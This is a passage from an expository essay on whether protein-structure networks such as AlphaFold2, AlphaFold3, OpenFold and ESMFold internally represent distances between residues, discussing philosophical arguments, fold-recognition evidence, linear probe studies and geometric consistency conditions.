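In the AI version, "accurately represents" replaces "approximately true", and there is no mention of theories. Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel defend these changes against three objections.

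One objection is that only statements can be true, and a network stores no statements. A reply is that truth is a special case of accurate representation. A map is neither true nor false, yet it can show the length of the Nile correctly. Realists need this broader notion anyway, because many philosophers now regard theories as families of models, and a model can be more or less accurate. For example, a damped pendulum given regular pushes models a longcase clock more accurately than a simple pendulum does.

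A more serious objection is that representation requires intentions. The philosopher Ronald Giere pointed out that any two things are similar in some respect and that similarity is symmetric. He therefore held that a model represents its target only because scientists intend certain similarities to matter. Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel reply that a representation must be about something, but no one has to intend it to be. The leading naturalistic theories explain what a state is about by its causes, its function or the structure it shares with what it represents, and they apply to brain states that no one chose. Rowbottom and colleagues see no reason why the same theories should exclude neural networks.

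This reply shows that AlphaFold2 could represent proteins, but each of those theories sets conditions that predictive success alone does not establish. To support the further claim that AlphaFold2 does represent proteins, its proponents say that the Evoformer determines which residues are in contact and that a scientist could use its output to narrow down the possible structures. Both points are true, but a state's usefulness to an outsider does not show that the network uses it, as in the case of the number that nothing reads.

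The remaining objection is that the standard argument concerns theories, and nobody can point to a theory inside a network. They reply that theories never succeed alone, and their example is Urbain Le Verrier's prediction of Neptune in 1846. Le Verrier worked backwards from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, using Newton's law of gravitation together with observations, estimated masses, planets idealised as points and mathematical approximations. He also assumed that the unseen planet orbited in the same plane as the others, and he estimated its distance with the Titius–Bode law, a numerical pattern that is not even approximately true. They attribute his success to the accuracy, on the whole, of this combination of theory, data and assumptions. A network's success can likewise be explained by its being accurate on the whole, even if nobody can label its parts.

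This generality makes the conclusion vague. If accuracy is a property of the machinery as a whole, a particular part may be as wrong as the Titius–Bode law, or may represent nothing. The argument cannot show that the pair array in particular is a representation, or that it represents distance and not, say, strength of covariation. They accept that the argument does not establish how AlphaFold2 represents its targets.

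### What success without representation would look like

Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel do not quantify the premises for AlphaFold2. They argue for the premise that success is unlikely without accurate representation by imagining a version of the network that systematically violates geometric constraints. Such a network would predict badly. But a network can also lack accurate representations of distance because none of its states represent distance and it computes coordinates another way. The premise requires success to be unlikely in that case too.

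The argument also depends on what counts as the representation. If the predicted coordinates count, the premise is nearly trivial, but the conclusion, like Galli's, concerns only the output. For the argument to apply to the intermediate activations, predictive success must be improbable without accurate activations, and that needs evidence.

They stress that AlphaFold2's present state explains its success, and that it would perform just as well if it had popped into existence on DeepMind's servers. Strictly historical theories would deny that a network that arose this way represents anything, as with Swampman. So on at least one of the theories they invoke, success alone cannot prove representation.

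*Explaining AI's successes* (2026) replaces its authors' earlier conclusion with a weaker one: predictive success supports the existence of "quasi-representations", which would count as representations if they were about anything. The new argument is compatible with anti-realism, and its worked example is GraphCast, a weather-forecasting network. The abstract of a talk, *What's hidden inside predictively successful deep learning models?*, introduces the same concept in response to two doubts about the speaker's earlier claim that the AI argument matches the traditional one.

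Claiming only quasi-representations makes the argument safer but less useful for folding networks. The states of a pair array could be organised just as representations of distance would be, and it would still be an open question whether they are about distances.

### Fold recognition as a rival explanation

Within a year of CASP14, Skolnick, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *AlphaFold 2*, proposed an explanation of the network's success that does not obviously involve estimating distances. They called the network a very sophisticated fold recognition algorithm. Fold recognition, or threading, is an older technique in which a program fits a new sequence to each structure in a library of known structures and keeps the best match, so it works only if the library contains the right fold. According to Skolnick and colleagues, the library is complete for single domains, the compact units that make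 up larger proteins, so a new domain will nearly always resemble one in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of solved structures. They added that AlphaFold2 had also learned how side chains repack locally.

In *AlphaInterp*, Feldman and Skolnick (2026) tested this idea on AlphaFold3 by interfering with its alignments. They took 400 single-chain proteins released after 30 September 2021, the cutoff for AlphaFold3's training data. Half had less than 30% sequence similarity to any structure released before the cutoff, and the other half were chosen without this limit. They used no templates, so the alignment was the only source of evolutionary information. The first two rows of the table compare predictions with solved structures, and the last two compare them with AlphaFold3's own prediction from the full alignment.

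| Alignment given to AlphaFold3 | Proteins | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 400 | Mean TM-score 0.94 |
| None | 400 | Mean TM-score 0.54 |
| Random sequences removed | 200 | Largely intact until more than 99% were gone, leaving 47 on average |
| Columns shuffled | 200 | Largely intact until more than 40% of columns were shuffled |
| 10 close relatives, over 80% identical | 61 | Close to that with no alignment |
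| 10 relatives chosen at random | 61 | Close to that with the full alignment |
| Up to 100 unrelated sequences | 61 | No better than with no alignment |
| 5 relatives, 30–60% identical | 183 | Mean TM-score 0.88 |
| 10 relatives, 30–60% identical | 183 | Mean TM-score 0.92 |

Shuffling a column of the sequence alignment redistributes its amino acids among the sequences, which preserves the frequency of each amino acid at that position but destroys the position's correlations with others. If AlphaFold3 inferred contacts mainly from covariation, its accuracy should drop when only a few columns are shuffled. It tolerated a good deal of shuffling, but shuffling up to 40% of columns still leaves most columns, and the correlations among them, intact.

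The results for very small alignments are harder to reconcile with a calculation from covariation. Two positions allow 20 × 20 = 400 combinations of amino acids, and ten sequences are too few to estimate their frequencies. The network must be supplying most of the structure from its weights and using the alignment to select which structure. Feldman and Skolnick's analysis of alignments with a single relative suggests how the alignment helps. When the relative was distant, it differed from the protein at about 86% of positions, so the few that matched had probably stayed the same for structural reasons. AlphaFold3 recovered 67.5% of the long-range contacts between these conserved positions. With a nearly identical relative it recovered only 31.5%, because most positions match whether or not they matter to the structure.

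Feldman and Skolnick conclude at one point that only the presence of evolutionary information matters, not its quantity or integrity. Their later tests refine this. Unrelated sequences were useless and close relatives nearly so, which means the information has to come from sequences that share the protein's ancestry and have diverged from it. In one version of *AlphaInterp* they call AlphaFold3 "a very sensitive fold recognition algorithm", but in the version of 29 May 2026 they suggest only that it functions similarly to one.

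Mutation experiments suggest the same. In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) changed up to 70% of the residues in 200 proteins, choosing substitutions that should disrupt the structure, such as a large polar residue in place of a small water-avoiding one. For single-chain proteins, AlphaFold on average still predicted the original fold with 40% of residues changed. ESMFold, which uses no alignment, departed from its original predictions after far fewer changes. AlphaFold3's confidence also tracked the quality of the best matching structure in its training set, as one would expect from fold recognition.

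Feldman and colleagues compared each prediction with the network's own earlier prediction, not with an experimental structure, so the results show insensitivity more directly than error. In *AlphaInterp*, the mutated sequences also kept the original protein's alignment, so much of the input still reflected the original fold. In an earlier test, though, the same group found little difference when they rebuilt the alignment from the mutated sequence.

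These findings weaken the premise that a network without accurate internal representations would seldom succeed. They also weaken the usual tests of generalisation. *AlphaInterp*'s "novel" proteins have unfamiliar sequences, but if the library of folds is nearly complete, most of them have familiar folds. A network that recognised folds would then do as well on these proteins as one that worked out each distance afresh. Success on new sequences therefore does little to show which of these a network is doing, and neither does a no miracles argument that relies on that success.

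### Can a network recognise a fold without representing distances?

The fold recognition account concerns where the network's knowledge comes from, and a claim about representation concerns the form of its internal states. The two conflict only under one view of how recognition works.

On that view, the trunk produces something like a catalogue number for the fold, and later steps turn it into coordinates. No state would represent the 6 Å distance between residues 20 and 60 of ORF8 until the end, because the distance would be implicit in the number and the weights that decode it. On another view, the alignment provides evidence that certain pairs are close, and the weights, which training has adapted to the arrangements found in real proteins, fill in the others. The network still depends on familiar folds, but it reaches them through states that could represent distances. Threading programs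 have commonly scored a match by the pairs of residues that a known fold would bring together, so fold recognition used geometry before neural networks took it over.

Two proteins can share a fold with a TM-score only slightly above 0.5, but AlphaFold3's predictions averaged 0.94 with full alignments. AlphaFold3 must therefore supply much detail specific to each protein, which counts against the idea that its internal states only identify a fold, as a catalogue number would. Some of that detail could come from the diffusion module, which runs after the trunk.

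*In silico evolution of globular protein folds from random sequences* reports a fold that the researchers did not find among natural proteins, so a catalogue of known folds should not contain it. They obtained it by simulating evolution from random sequences, using ESMFold to predict the structures. AlphaFold3's pLDDT for the optimised sequence was only 41.6 without related sequences, but rose to 95.9 with an alignment of sequences from the simulation. If AlphaFold3 could only choose among whole stored folds, the alignment should not have helped so much. The result counts against matching whole folds but not against matching smaller pieces, because the new fold may still consist of familiar fragments. It is also limited evidence because pLDDT measures the model's confidence in a prediction, not its accuracy.

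*Dissecting the Black Box of AlphaFold in Protein–Protein Complex Assembly* (2026) reports that AlphaFold3 and AlphaFold-Multimer, a version of AlphaFold2 for complexes, rely little on correlated mutations between two proteins to predict how they fit together. The networks rely more on the geometry of the single chains and on patterns at the interface. If this is right, pattern matching in these networks can itself depend on geometry.

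The distogram head gives the clearest reason to think that a network that recognises folds also encodes distances in its internal states. In AlphaFold3, as in AlphaFold2, the head is a single linear map, so any distance it predicts correctly must be readable from the numbers for that residue pair in the same way for every fold. A label that only identified the fold would need a different translation for each fold and each pair of positions, which one linear map cannot provide. The pair array at the end of the trunk therefore contains states that meet the criteria of information and usable format, however the network arrived at them.

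Feldman and Skolnick's own probes are consistent with this, though the results are weaker than one might expect. They trained a linear model to predict Cα distances from the pair array and tested it on held-out proteins. The share of variance explained (R²) rose gradually from 0.31 near the input to 0.47 after the last pass through the trunk, as did balanced accuracy for contacts, from 0.64 to 0.70, where guessing gives 0.5. When they removed the alignments, the array became less compact and the distograms less certain.

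They also compared 100 proteins in five fold groups, with less than 25% sequence identity within a group. After the Pairformer, but not before it, the pair arrays of two proteins with the same fold were more alike at structurally matching positions than at randomly chosen ones. One would expect this result whether the Pairformer identified the fold or computed the distances, because matching positions in the same fold have similar distances.

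In another experiment, Feldman and Skolnick copied the final pair array of an almost perfectly predicted protein into proteins that AlphaFold3 had predicted badly. The distograms became much more certain, and their mean entropy, a measure of how spread out the predicted distances are, fell by 0.268. They take this as evidence that certainty is transferable between unrelated proteins. But the distogram head treats each pair separately, so copying an array into it must reproduce the donor's distogram for every copied pair. Since they did not report whether the patched arrays changed the predicted coordinates, the experiment is not evidence that the structure-building steps use these states as distances.

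Internal states may well differ in how much they depend on the alignment. *bish-bash-fold* sorts features extracted from AlphaFold3 and Boltz-2 into those that the alignment activates, those it silences, those that follow the sequence, and those that reflect the model's own prior. It also finds AlphaFold3 less sensitive to degraded input than Boltz-2. A single label such as "fold recognition" or "geometric reasoning" may therefore fit some states in a network but not others. These results do not settle whether the prior in the weights is a library of shapes or something closer to physics, such as an approximate energy function.

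### Kieval's argument from architecture

Kieval (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, is more sceptical about predictive success. Kieval argues that accurate prediction does not make a neural network a scientific representation, but that a design based on knowledge of the target can help make it one. Kieval uses "scientific representation" to mean a model that entitles its users to draw conclusions about its target, a kind of reasoning philosophers call surrogative inference.

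The argument starts from accounts on which a model represents through a substantive relation, such as similarity or shared structure, that its users establish by interpreting its parts. A linear statistical model meets this standard because each coefficient gives the change in the prediction when one variable changes and the others stay fixed. Users of a deep network do not ordinarily interpret any of its millions of weights. Emily Sullivan has compared such networks to highly idealised scientific toy models, which can represent their targets without closely resembling them. Kieval agrees that building a network involves idealisation, but points out that scientists reason with the interpreted parts of a toy model, while users of a network simply read off its prediction.

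Deflationary accounts do without a substantive relation and tie representation to the practices that justify surrogative inferences. Khalifa, Millson and Risjord list five requirements for such a justification:

- derivation: the conclusion follows from the model;
- characterisation: users interpret the model's elements in the light of what they know about the target;
- relevance: the model, so interpreted, can answer the question at hand;
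- measurement: users have sound ways of assigning values;
- no defeaters: no known fact undermines the inference.

In Kieval's view, choices about data and architecture can secure relevance and measurement, and reading off a prediction is a minimal case of derivation. The requirement of characterisation, however, is not met. Keeping that requirement would imply that some of science's most successful tools represent nothing, but without it, any inference from one thing to another would make the first a representation of the second, and the notion of representation would become almost empty.

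Kieval's solution is "indirect characterisation". Engineers who cannot interpret a network's weights can still use what they know about the target to limit or steer what it learns. When these constraints suit the problem, they provide defeasible warrant (a reason that further evidence can overturn) for thinking that the trained network's states track real structure. The warrant is weaker for a generic network applied with little regard for the subject. The strength of the warrant depends on facts about the specific problem and on engineers' experience with similar architectures.

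AlphaFold2 is Kieval's example of a well-chosen design. In Kieval's description, it requires the estimated distances between amino acids to satisfy the triangle inequality, which limits how far apart two residues can be when both lie near a third. This overstates what the architecture does. Leaving out a normalisation step, a triangle multiplicative update is

zᵢⱼ ← zᵢⱼ + gᵢⱼ ⊙ Linear( Σₖ aᵢₖ ⊙ bⱼₖ )

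Here k is a third residue, aᵢₖ and bⱼₖ are vectors the network computes from the pair entries for (i, k) and (j, k), gᵢⱼ is a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that scales the result, and ⊙ multiplies vectors element by element. The step combines information about the three pairs in a triangle of residues, but it does not compare distances or reject impossible ones. Before training, the weights are random, and the same formula operates on numbers unrelated to distances. The design makes triangle relations easy for the network to learn, but whether the decoded distances obey them has to be measured.

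The case for attributing representations of geometry to AlphaFold2 therefore rests on both its design and its training. The distogram loss arguably supports this case more than the triangle updates do, because the loss concerns distances specifically, while the triangle updates would work just as well on some other relation between residues. Kieval's account concerns architecture, but designers can build knowledge of the target into a training objective just as deliberately, and extending the account to objectives would strengthen it. The extended account would still support few conclusions about the middle blocks, which the loss does not supervise directly.

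Other folding networks don't divide clearly into generic and theory-based designs. ESMFold's language model has much the same basic architecture as models for English text, while its trunk resembles AlphaFold2's. By Kieval's standard, there would be more reason to attribute geometric states to the trunk than to the language model that supplies its input. AlphaFold3's design is partly more generic than AlphaFold2's, since it uses a diffusion model, a type also common in image generation, and it predicts more accurately how proteins bind to one another. Kieval could answer that AlphaFold3's Pairformer still has triangle operations, or that greater accuracy doesn't by itself justify attributing representations. The second answer fits the argument better, since Kieval argues that accurate prediction is not enough.

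Kieval also holds that probing and activation patching aim at the wrong target, because they explain what the network does without giving scientists a representation of the protein that they can reason with. This is a fair point about representation in the relational sense, but the same experiments can still test the functional claim. They are also the natural way to check Kieval's own proposal. If the warrant from design is defeasible, finding that the decoded distances are impossible, or make no difference to the predicted structure, would defeat it.

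## Whether distances can be decoded from the activations

Researchers test whether a trained network's activations represent geometry by trying to decode it from them. Jumper and colleagues did this in the original AlphaFold2 paper, using extra structure modules that they trained for each of the 48 Evoformer blocks.

### Reading a structure from every block

Jumper and colleagues describe each of the 192 intermediate structures as the network's "belief" about the most likely structure at that block. After the first few blocks, the structures improve smoothly in small steps until their accuracy stops rising. LmrP's two domains fold early, but how they pack against each other keeps changing for longer.

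The structure module has eight passes of attention and weights trained to produce correct structures. If it builds a good structure from the arrays at block 5, they contain enough information for a module this powerful to do so. But the module may compute much of the geometry itself, and the result does not show which of the two arrays holds the information or in what form. Because of recycling, only the first 48 structures show how geometry arises from the alignment.

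### How a linear probe works

A simpler reader gives a result that is easier to interpret. A linear probe on the pair array predicts the distance between residues i and j as

d̂ᵢⱼ = w·zᵢⱼ + b

where zᵢⱼ is the vector for the pair, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The researcher chooses the w and b that minimise the squared error on a training set of proteins, leaves the network's own weights alone, and then tests the probe on other proteins. The same w and b serve every pair.

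Suppose the vectors had three numbers instead of 128, and fitting gave w = (−4, 2, 1) and b = 12. For a pair with z = (1.5, −0.5, 2), the probe predicts −6 − 1 + 2 + 12 = 7 Å. If the true distance is 5 Å, the error is 2 Å.

The usual score is R², the share of the variation in distance that the probe accounts for:

R² = 1 − Σ(d − d̂)² / Σ(d − d̄)²

Here d̄ is the mean true distance. For example, if four pairs have true distances of 5, 8, 15 and 20 Å, d̄ is 12 Å, and the squared deviations from it add up to 138. If a probe predicts 7, 8, 13 and 21 Å, its errors are 2, 0, 2 and 1 Å, and their squares add up to 9, so R² is 1 − 9/138, or about 0.93. A probe that always guessed the mean would score 0, and a worse one would score below 0.

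R² depends on how much the distances vary, so it does not directly give an error in ångströms. In a protein whose distances have a standard deviation of 10 Å, an R² of 0.93 means a typical error of about 2.6 Å, and an R² of 0.50 means about 7 Å. For neighbours in the chain, whose Cα atoms are nearly always 3.8 Å apart, R² is close to meaningless.

### Decoding distances from OpenFold

Khire, Manikandan and colleagues (2026) carried out the most detailed study of this kind, *Match and Correct*. They ran OpenFold without recycling and saved the pair array after each of its 48 Evoformer blocks, numbered 0 to 47. Their 552 proteins came from CAMEO, which tests prediction programs on newly released structures, and ECOD, a database that classifies protein domains by ancestry. They included only proteins that OpenFold predicted well, with a TM-score above 0.7 against the experimental structure.

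The probes had to predict the Cα distances in OpenFold's own final structure, not those in the experimental one. This target is the same at every block, so any change in the score comes from the activations. For each pair, the probes received the vectors for both (i, j) and (j, i), which makes 256 numbers. Khire and colleagues fitted four kinds of probe at each block:

- a shared linear probe, with one set of weights for all proteins;
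- a gated linear probe, with separate weights for each of six ranges of separation along the chain;
- a per-protein linear probe, fitted to some pairs of a protein and tested on its other pairs;
- a shared nonlinear probe made with XGBoost, a program that adds up the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees.

They tested the three shared kinds only on proteins outside the probe's training set, and gave every protein equal weight.

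The R² of the shared linear probe rose from 0.50 at block 0 to 0.83 at about block 18, was nearly flat until block 33 (0.84), and then rose to 0.93 at block 47. The per-protein and XGBoost probes followed the same pattern at about the same blocks.

Khire and colleagues then turned the decoded distances into structures by multidimensional scaling. This method squares the distances and subtracts row and column averages to get a table of dot products between the residues' positions. The three largest components of that table give coordinates. Distances cannot distinguish a shape from its mirror image, so they compared both versions with OpenFold's final structure and kept the better TM-score. For all four probes, the average TM-score was above 0.4 in the earliest blocks, passed 0.5 by block 9 and 0.7 by block 18. The 257 fitted numbers of the shared linear probe are therefore enough to recover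 roughly the right fold after about ten blocks, without any other knowledge of proteins.

The TM-scores somewhat overstate the accuracy of the individual distances. Multidimensional scaling fits a few hundred coordinates to thousands of distances, so errors that differ from pair to pair partly cancel. It also returns a shape even when the distances violate the triangle inequality, so a good reconstruction does not show that the distances were consistent.

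Up to about block 20, the average error fell at every range of distance. Between blocks 20 and 30, it rose for pairs 5 to 10 Å apart with all four probes and for pairs under 5 Å apart with three of them, but hardly changed for pairs 10 to 40 Å apart. From block 30 onward, it fell at every range. The overall R² was nearly flat between blocks 20 and 30 because distant pairs account for most of the variance, so it doesn't show that distances became harder to decode for close pairs, which include the contacts.

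These scores measure how well the distance between two residues can be decoded from that pair's own vectors. Khire and colleagues note that information about the distance between residues 20 and 60 may also lie in the vectors for other pairs, which their probes were not given. Because they excluded poorly predicted proteins, the scores also provide little information about the array when OpenFold gets the fold wrong.

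### Separation along the chain

Some of the R² of 0.50 after one block must come from the residues' separation along the chain, which the pair array contains from the start, so the full value is not evidence that the network represents the fold this early. Each separation up to 32 has its own learned vector, so a linear probe can in principle assign each one its average distance. In a protein of 106 residues such as ORF8, separations up to 32 cover about half the pairs, and the probe would assign the rest a single value.

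Two controls would show how much of the 0.50 is due to this: a probe given only the separation, and a probe on the same architecture with random weights. Khire and colleagues report neither. Their gated probe is not a substitute, because it uses the activations as well as the separation.

In *Structure, Not Sequence*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) compared linear probes on the pair array in ESMFold's trunk with a baseline that used only the separation between residues along the chain. They fitted the probes to 60,000 residue pairs from 500 proteins and tested them on held-out proteins. The pair array gave an R² of 0.62 at block 24 and 0.67 at block 47, while separation alone gave 0.03. But the baseline is weak because it gives separation a single weight, so it can only describe a distance that grows steadily with separation. In a folded protein the chain turns back on itself, so distance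 levels off. A lookup table with one distance for each separation would do better, but how much better in OpenFold is unknown.

Separation was available from the start, so it cannot explain the later rise from 0.50 to 0.93. The rise is therefore better evidence than the first score that the trunk makes geometry easier to decode.

Scores from different studies are not comparable without details of which proteins and residue pairs were used and how the scores were averaged over proteins, because each of these can change the score. Lu and colleagues report an R² of about 0.9 for a linear probe in the late blocks of ESMFold, while Liu and colleagues found 0.67 for the same network.

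Liu and colleagues also show how a probe can score well by detecting something other than its target. They searched ESMFold's trunk for individual features that detect glycosylation, the attachment of sugars to a protein. They scored each feature by AUROC, the probability that it is higher at a randomly chosen true site than at a randomly chosen other residue, so 0.5 is chance. The best feature scored 0.950. However, sugars of the relevant type attach to asparagine, and the feature did little more than detect asparagine. When they compared residues only with others of the same amino acid, the score fell to 0.563. A distance probe needs a similar test of whether it can tell pairs that are close in space from distant ones when all the pairs are equally far apart in the chain.

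### The effect of the distogram loss

The distogram loss trains the network to produce a final pair array from which a linear map can recover Cβ distances. Khire and colleagues decoded Cα distances, which are close to Cβ distances. They also took their target distances from the structure module, which builds its coordinates from the same array. The R² of 0.93 at block 47 is therefore little more than a check that two outputs of one network agree.

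The score of 0.83 at block 18 is more informative, because no loss term acts directly on that block. Liu and colleagues make the same point about block 24 of ESMFold. Supervision may still explain the score. Each block adds its update to the array, so whatever block 18 writes along the directions that the distogram head reads remains at the end unless a later block cancels it. Training adjusts all 48 blocks together, and could reward an early block for starting to write distances in the head's format. Alternatively, distances in this format may help later blocks, for example by directing attention to residues that are close together.

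To separate these explanations, someone would have to train the network without the distogram term and fit the probes again. The FAPE loss would still reward accurate structures, but nothing would require the pair array to hold distances in a linear form.

Some engineers expect a distogram loss to help keep distances decodable. *UMA-Inverse* (2026) describes a network that chooses an amino-acid sequence for a given backbone, the reverse of structure prediction. During training, its designers attached a distogram head to the pair array, with a loss weight of 0.2, to force the array to remain "explicitly structure-predictive". They discarded the head afterwards. They did not rely on the main loss to keep distances readable, even though the network already received the coordinates as input. This is a reason for a design choice and not a measurement, but it supports the view that engineers can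 make distances decodable late in the network by training for it.

### Stronger probes and leaky tests

A strong probe may compute the distances itself, so it is reassuring when weak and strong probes agree. Khire and colleagues found the same three phases with XGBoost as with the linear probes, so the pattern does not depend on one type of probe. But a linear probe can still benefit from nonlinear processing of its inputs. Liu and colleagues also fitted a linear probe to the output of a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. This probe reached an R² of 0.69 at block 47, slightly above the 0.67 from the raw vector. Because the autoencoder uses a nonlinear step to find the active features, the probe was not linear in the activations.

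The per-protein probe can be too easy a test because it trains on some residue pairs in a protein and predicts the distances of the others. Residues 20 and 21 are 3.8 Å apart, so their distances to residue 60 can differ by at most 3.8 Å, and a probe trained on one distance can closely predict the other. Fitting a separate probe to each protein would also succeed even if the network encoded distances differently in every protein. The shared probe is stronger evidence because it applies the same mapping from activations to distances to proteins it was not trained on.

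Chauhan (2026), in *When Does Structure Help?*, measured how much the split between training and test data affects predictions of how much each residue moves in a simulation of the protein. When residues from one protein appeared in both sets, activations from the language model ESM-2 gave a correlation of 0.672 with the simulated values, compared with about 0.600 for AlphaFold2's pair array. When each protein appeared in only one set, the correlations fell to 0.407 for ESM-2 and 0.436 for AlphaFold2. Flexible proteins have many flexible residues, so a probe can score well by recognising a protein from the training set.

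### Contacts in models that train only on sequences

Protein language models can be used to test whether networks represent geometry without structural supervision. They are trained to predict hidden amino acids in a sequence from the rest. This training uses no distances, so if contacts can be decoded from the activations, that information would be there even though the models were not trained to predict it.

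The early work looked at attention. Each layer of a language model has several attention heads, and each head assigns a weight to every pair of residues. These weights form a grid of the same shape as a contact map. In *BERTology Meets Biology* (2020), Vig, Madani and colleagues compared the two in five models and found that attention in the deepest layers aligned strongly with contacts. In 2021 Rao and colleagues turned this into a probe. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives its formula:

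p(i and j in contact) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β₀ − Σ βₖₗ aᵢⱼᵏˡ))

The sum runs over every head k of every layer l, aᵢⱼᵏˡ is that head's attention between i and j after a correction for background, and the β values are fitted. A penalty drives most of the β values to zero. The probe needs few examples, and the 2026 study fitted it on 20 protein chains. Rao and colleagues' probe for the model ESM-1b used about 102 of the 660 heads. The signal was so concentrated in a few heads that a plain average of the ten best beat the fitted probe.

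A later method, published by Zhang and colleagues in 2024, uses the model's predictions instead of its activations. They replaced each residue in turn with each of the 19 alternatives and recorded how the predictions at other positions changed. Pairs of residues that strongly affect each other's predictions tend to be in contact. For ORF8, this takes 19 × 106, or 2,014, runs of the model.

*Protein contacts are already in the attention* (Thorstenson, 2026) compared the two approaches on proteins that the models had probably not seen in training. It measured precision on long-range contacts, counting only pairs of residues at least 24 positions apart in the sequence. For a protein of L residues, this is the share of the L/2 highest-scoring pairs that are in contact. Zhang and colleagues' method with ESM-2 scored 0.733 on an established benchmark. It scored 0.369 on 29 proteins that were released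 after the models' training data and had no close relatives in a large sequence database. On the same 29 proteins, the average of ten attention heads, chosen with only ten labelled proteins, scored 0.459. Both methods scored 30 to 36 percentage points lower on the newer proteins than on the benchmark. Thorstenson treats this drop as an upper limit on the effect of memorisation, since the newer proteins may also be harder.

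Even the lower figures are far above what random pairs would give, so the models do acquire information about contacts from sequences. Batra and Keluskar (2026), in *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling*, tested whether they do so by learning the correlated mutations that Potts models extract from alignments, as many researchers assume. They consistently renamed the amino acids, so that, for example, every leucine in a family became a lysine and every lysine something else. This leaves every correlation between columns intact, and they prove that a Potts model fitted to the renamed alignment gives the same contacts. But after a random renaming of all 20 letters, only 1.5% of ESM-2's top contacts matched its original ones, averaged over nine proteins. On ubiquitin, its precision fell from 0.737 to 0.053, while the Potts model's stayed at 0.316.

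The models evidently depend on the chemical properties of the amino acids. When Batra and Keluskar replaced amino acids only with similar ones, such as leucine with isoleucine, ESM-2 kept 65.5% of its predicted contacts. In cytochrome c, such swaps at 76 of 104 positions preserved 69.9% of contacts, while random substitutions at the same positions preserved 1.3%.

Batra and Keluskar argue that the loss of overlap is not simply due to renamed sequences being unlike natural proteins. The probability the model gave the sequences stopped falling after about six letters had changed, while the overlap went on falling from 35% to 1.5%. The test is still hard on ESM-2, because it receives one sequence and must supply the family's correlations from weights trained on the original letters. A stored Potts model would fail in the same way if someone renamed only its input. The test is fairer to MSA Transformer,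 which reads the whole alignment, but that model kept only 14.7% of its contacts, so it does not calculate contacts from correlations in the alignment alone. Contacts can still be decoded, but the renaming results show that a decoded contact map is poor evidence about the method that produced it.

### When a probe finds nothing

Although contact probes succeed on attention, Liu and colleagues got poor results when they used a linear probe to predict the distance between two residues from their ESM-2 vectors and the products of the vectors' corresponding elements. With the final layer of the 3-billion-weight model used in ESMFold, R² was −0.11, worse than guessing the mean. The AUROC for predicting contacts was 0.636, which rose to 0.954 when the probe also received features from ESMFold's trunk.

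The language model's final layer does contain information about the fold. Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, removed every other ESM-2 layer from ESMFold's input. On 17 CASP14 proteins, the average backbone error was 2.9 Å, compared with 3.1 Å for the normal network and 15.1 Å with all the layers removed. The final layer therefore contains nearly all the information that the trunk needs from the language model. The probe failed because this information was in a form it could not decode, and the trunk converts it into one that a linear probe can decode.

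The 128 numbers that the pair array holds for each pair of residues encode more than distance. Two neighbouring beta strands can run in the same direction or in opposite directions, and the average distance between paired residues differs by only 0.05 Å between the two cases. Distance alone distinguishes them at near chance, with an AUROC of 0.511, while features from the pair array reach 0.965.

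### AlphaFold2 activations compared with a language model's

If the trunk's activations carry geometry that a language model's do not, they should better predict other properties that depend on shape. Chauhan's comparison tests this with an "information bonus", the score of a linear probe on AlphaFold2's activations minus the score of the same kind of probe on ESM-2's. AlphaFold2 ran without an alignment, so both models received a single sequence. The table gives correlations for the first two tasks and AUROC for the others.

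| Task | AlphaFold2 single array | AlphaFold2 pair array | ESM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of binding to a small molecule | 0.307 | 0.278 | 0.449 |
| Amount of movement of each residue | 0.401 | 0.436 | 0.407 |
| More or less mobile than the protein's median | 0.762 | 0.764 | 0.824 |
| Whether a residue is an allosteric site | 0.548 | 0.497 | 0.485 |

ESM-2 was clearly better at predicting binding strength and at sorting residues by mobility. AlphaFold2 did better on allosteric sites, where a molecule can bind and alter the protein's behaviour elsewhere. Chauhan attributes this advantage to geometry that the trunk preserves. The evidence is weak because the data cover only 47 proteins and a score of 0.548 is barely above chance. The binding task is also a poor test of geometry because the probe received no information about the molecule that binds.

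The study provides less evidence about distances than its use of the pair array suggests, because it used only the entries that relate each residue to itself, zᵢᵢ, which have no distance to encode. It did not use the entries from which Khire and colleagues decoded distances. AlphaFold2 is also much less accurate without an alignment, so its activations may have represented a less accurate fold than usual.

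Liu and colleagues' results for ESMFold suggest why the gain is so uneven. Adding trunk features to the language model's vectors greatly improved the detection of contacts but left the detection of buried residues unchanged at 0.827. The language model's vectors already contained the information a linear probe could use to detect properties of single residues, and the trunk added information about relations between residues.

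## Whether the decoded distances fit together as a three-dimensional shape

A probe on the pair array estimates the distance between two residues at a time, so each estimate can be plausible even if no protein could have all those distances together. For the array to represent a protein's structure, the decoded distances must therefore also be consistent with a single three-dimensional shape.

### The conditions for a possible shape

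The longest side of a triangle cannot exceed the sum of the other two. If a probe decodes 4 Å between residues A and B, 5 Å between A and C, and 12 Å between B and C, the last distance is 3 Å too long, because the path from B to C through A is only 9 Å. The 106 residues of ORF8 form 192,920 triples, and each must satisfy this triangle inequality.

Decoded distances can satisfy the triangle inequality for every triple of residues and still not fit together in three dimensions. Suppose five residues are each decoded as 6 Å from the other four. Every triple forms an equilateral triangle, so the inequality always holds. But in three dimensions at most four points can all be equally far apart, as the corners of a regular tetrahedron. The only point equally far from all four corners is the centre, which is about 3.7 Å from each, so no position for the fifth residue is 6 Å from all the others.

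The exact condition uses the matrix behind multidimensional scaling, the method that Khire and colleagues used to turn decoded distances into structures. Let D² be the table of squared distances among n residues, and let J be the matrix that subtracts averages (the identity matrix minus 1/n in every position). Then

B = −½ J D² J

If the distances come from real points, each entry of B is the dot product of two residues' positions, measured from the centre of all the points. Each eigenvalue of B is then the sum of the squared coordinates along one of a set of perpendicular axes. A sum of squares can't be negative, and a fourth positive eigenvalue would need a fourth dimension. The distances fit in three dimensions exactly when B has no negative eigenvalues and at most three positive ones. The five equidistant residues give four eigenvalues of 18 and one of 0, so they fit in four dimensions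 but not three. The impossible triangle of 4, 5 and 12 Å gives eigenvalues of about 72, 0 and −10.

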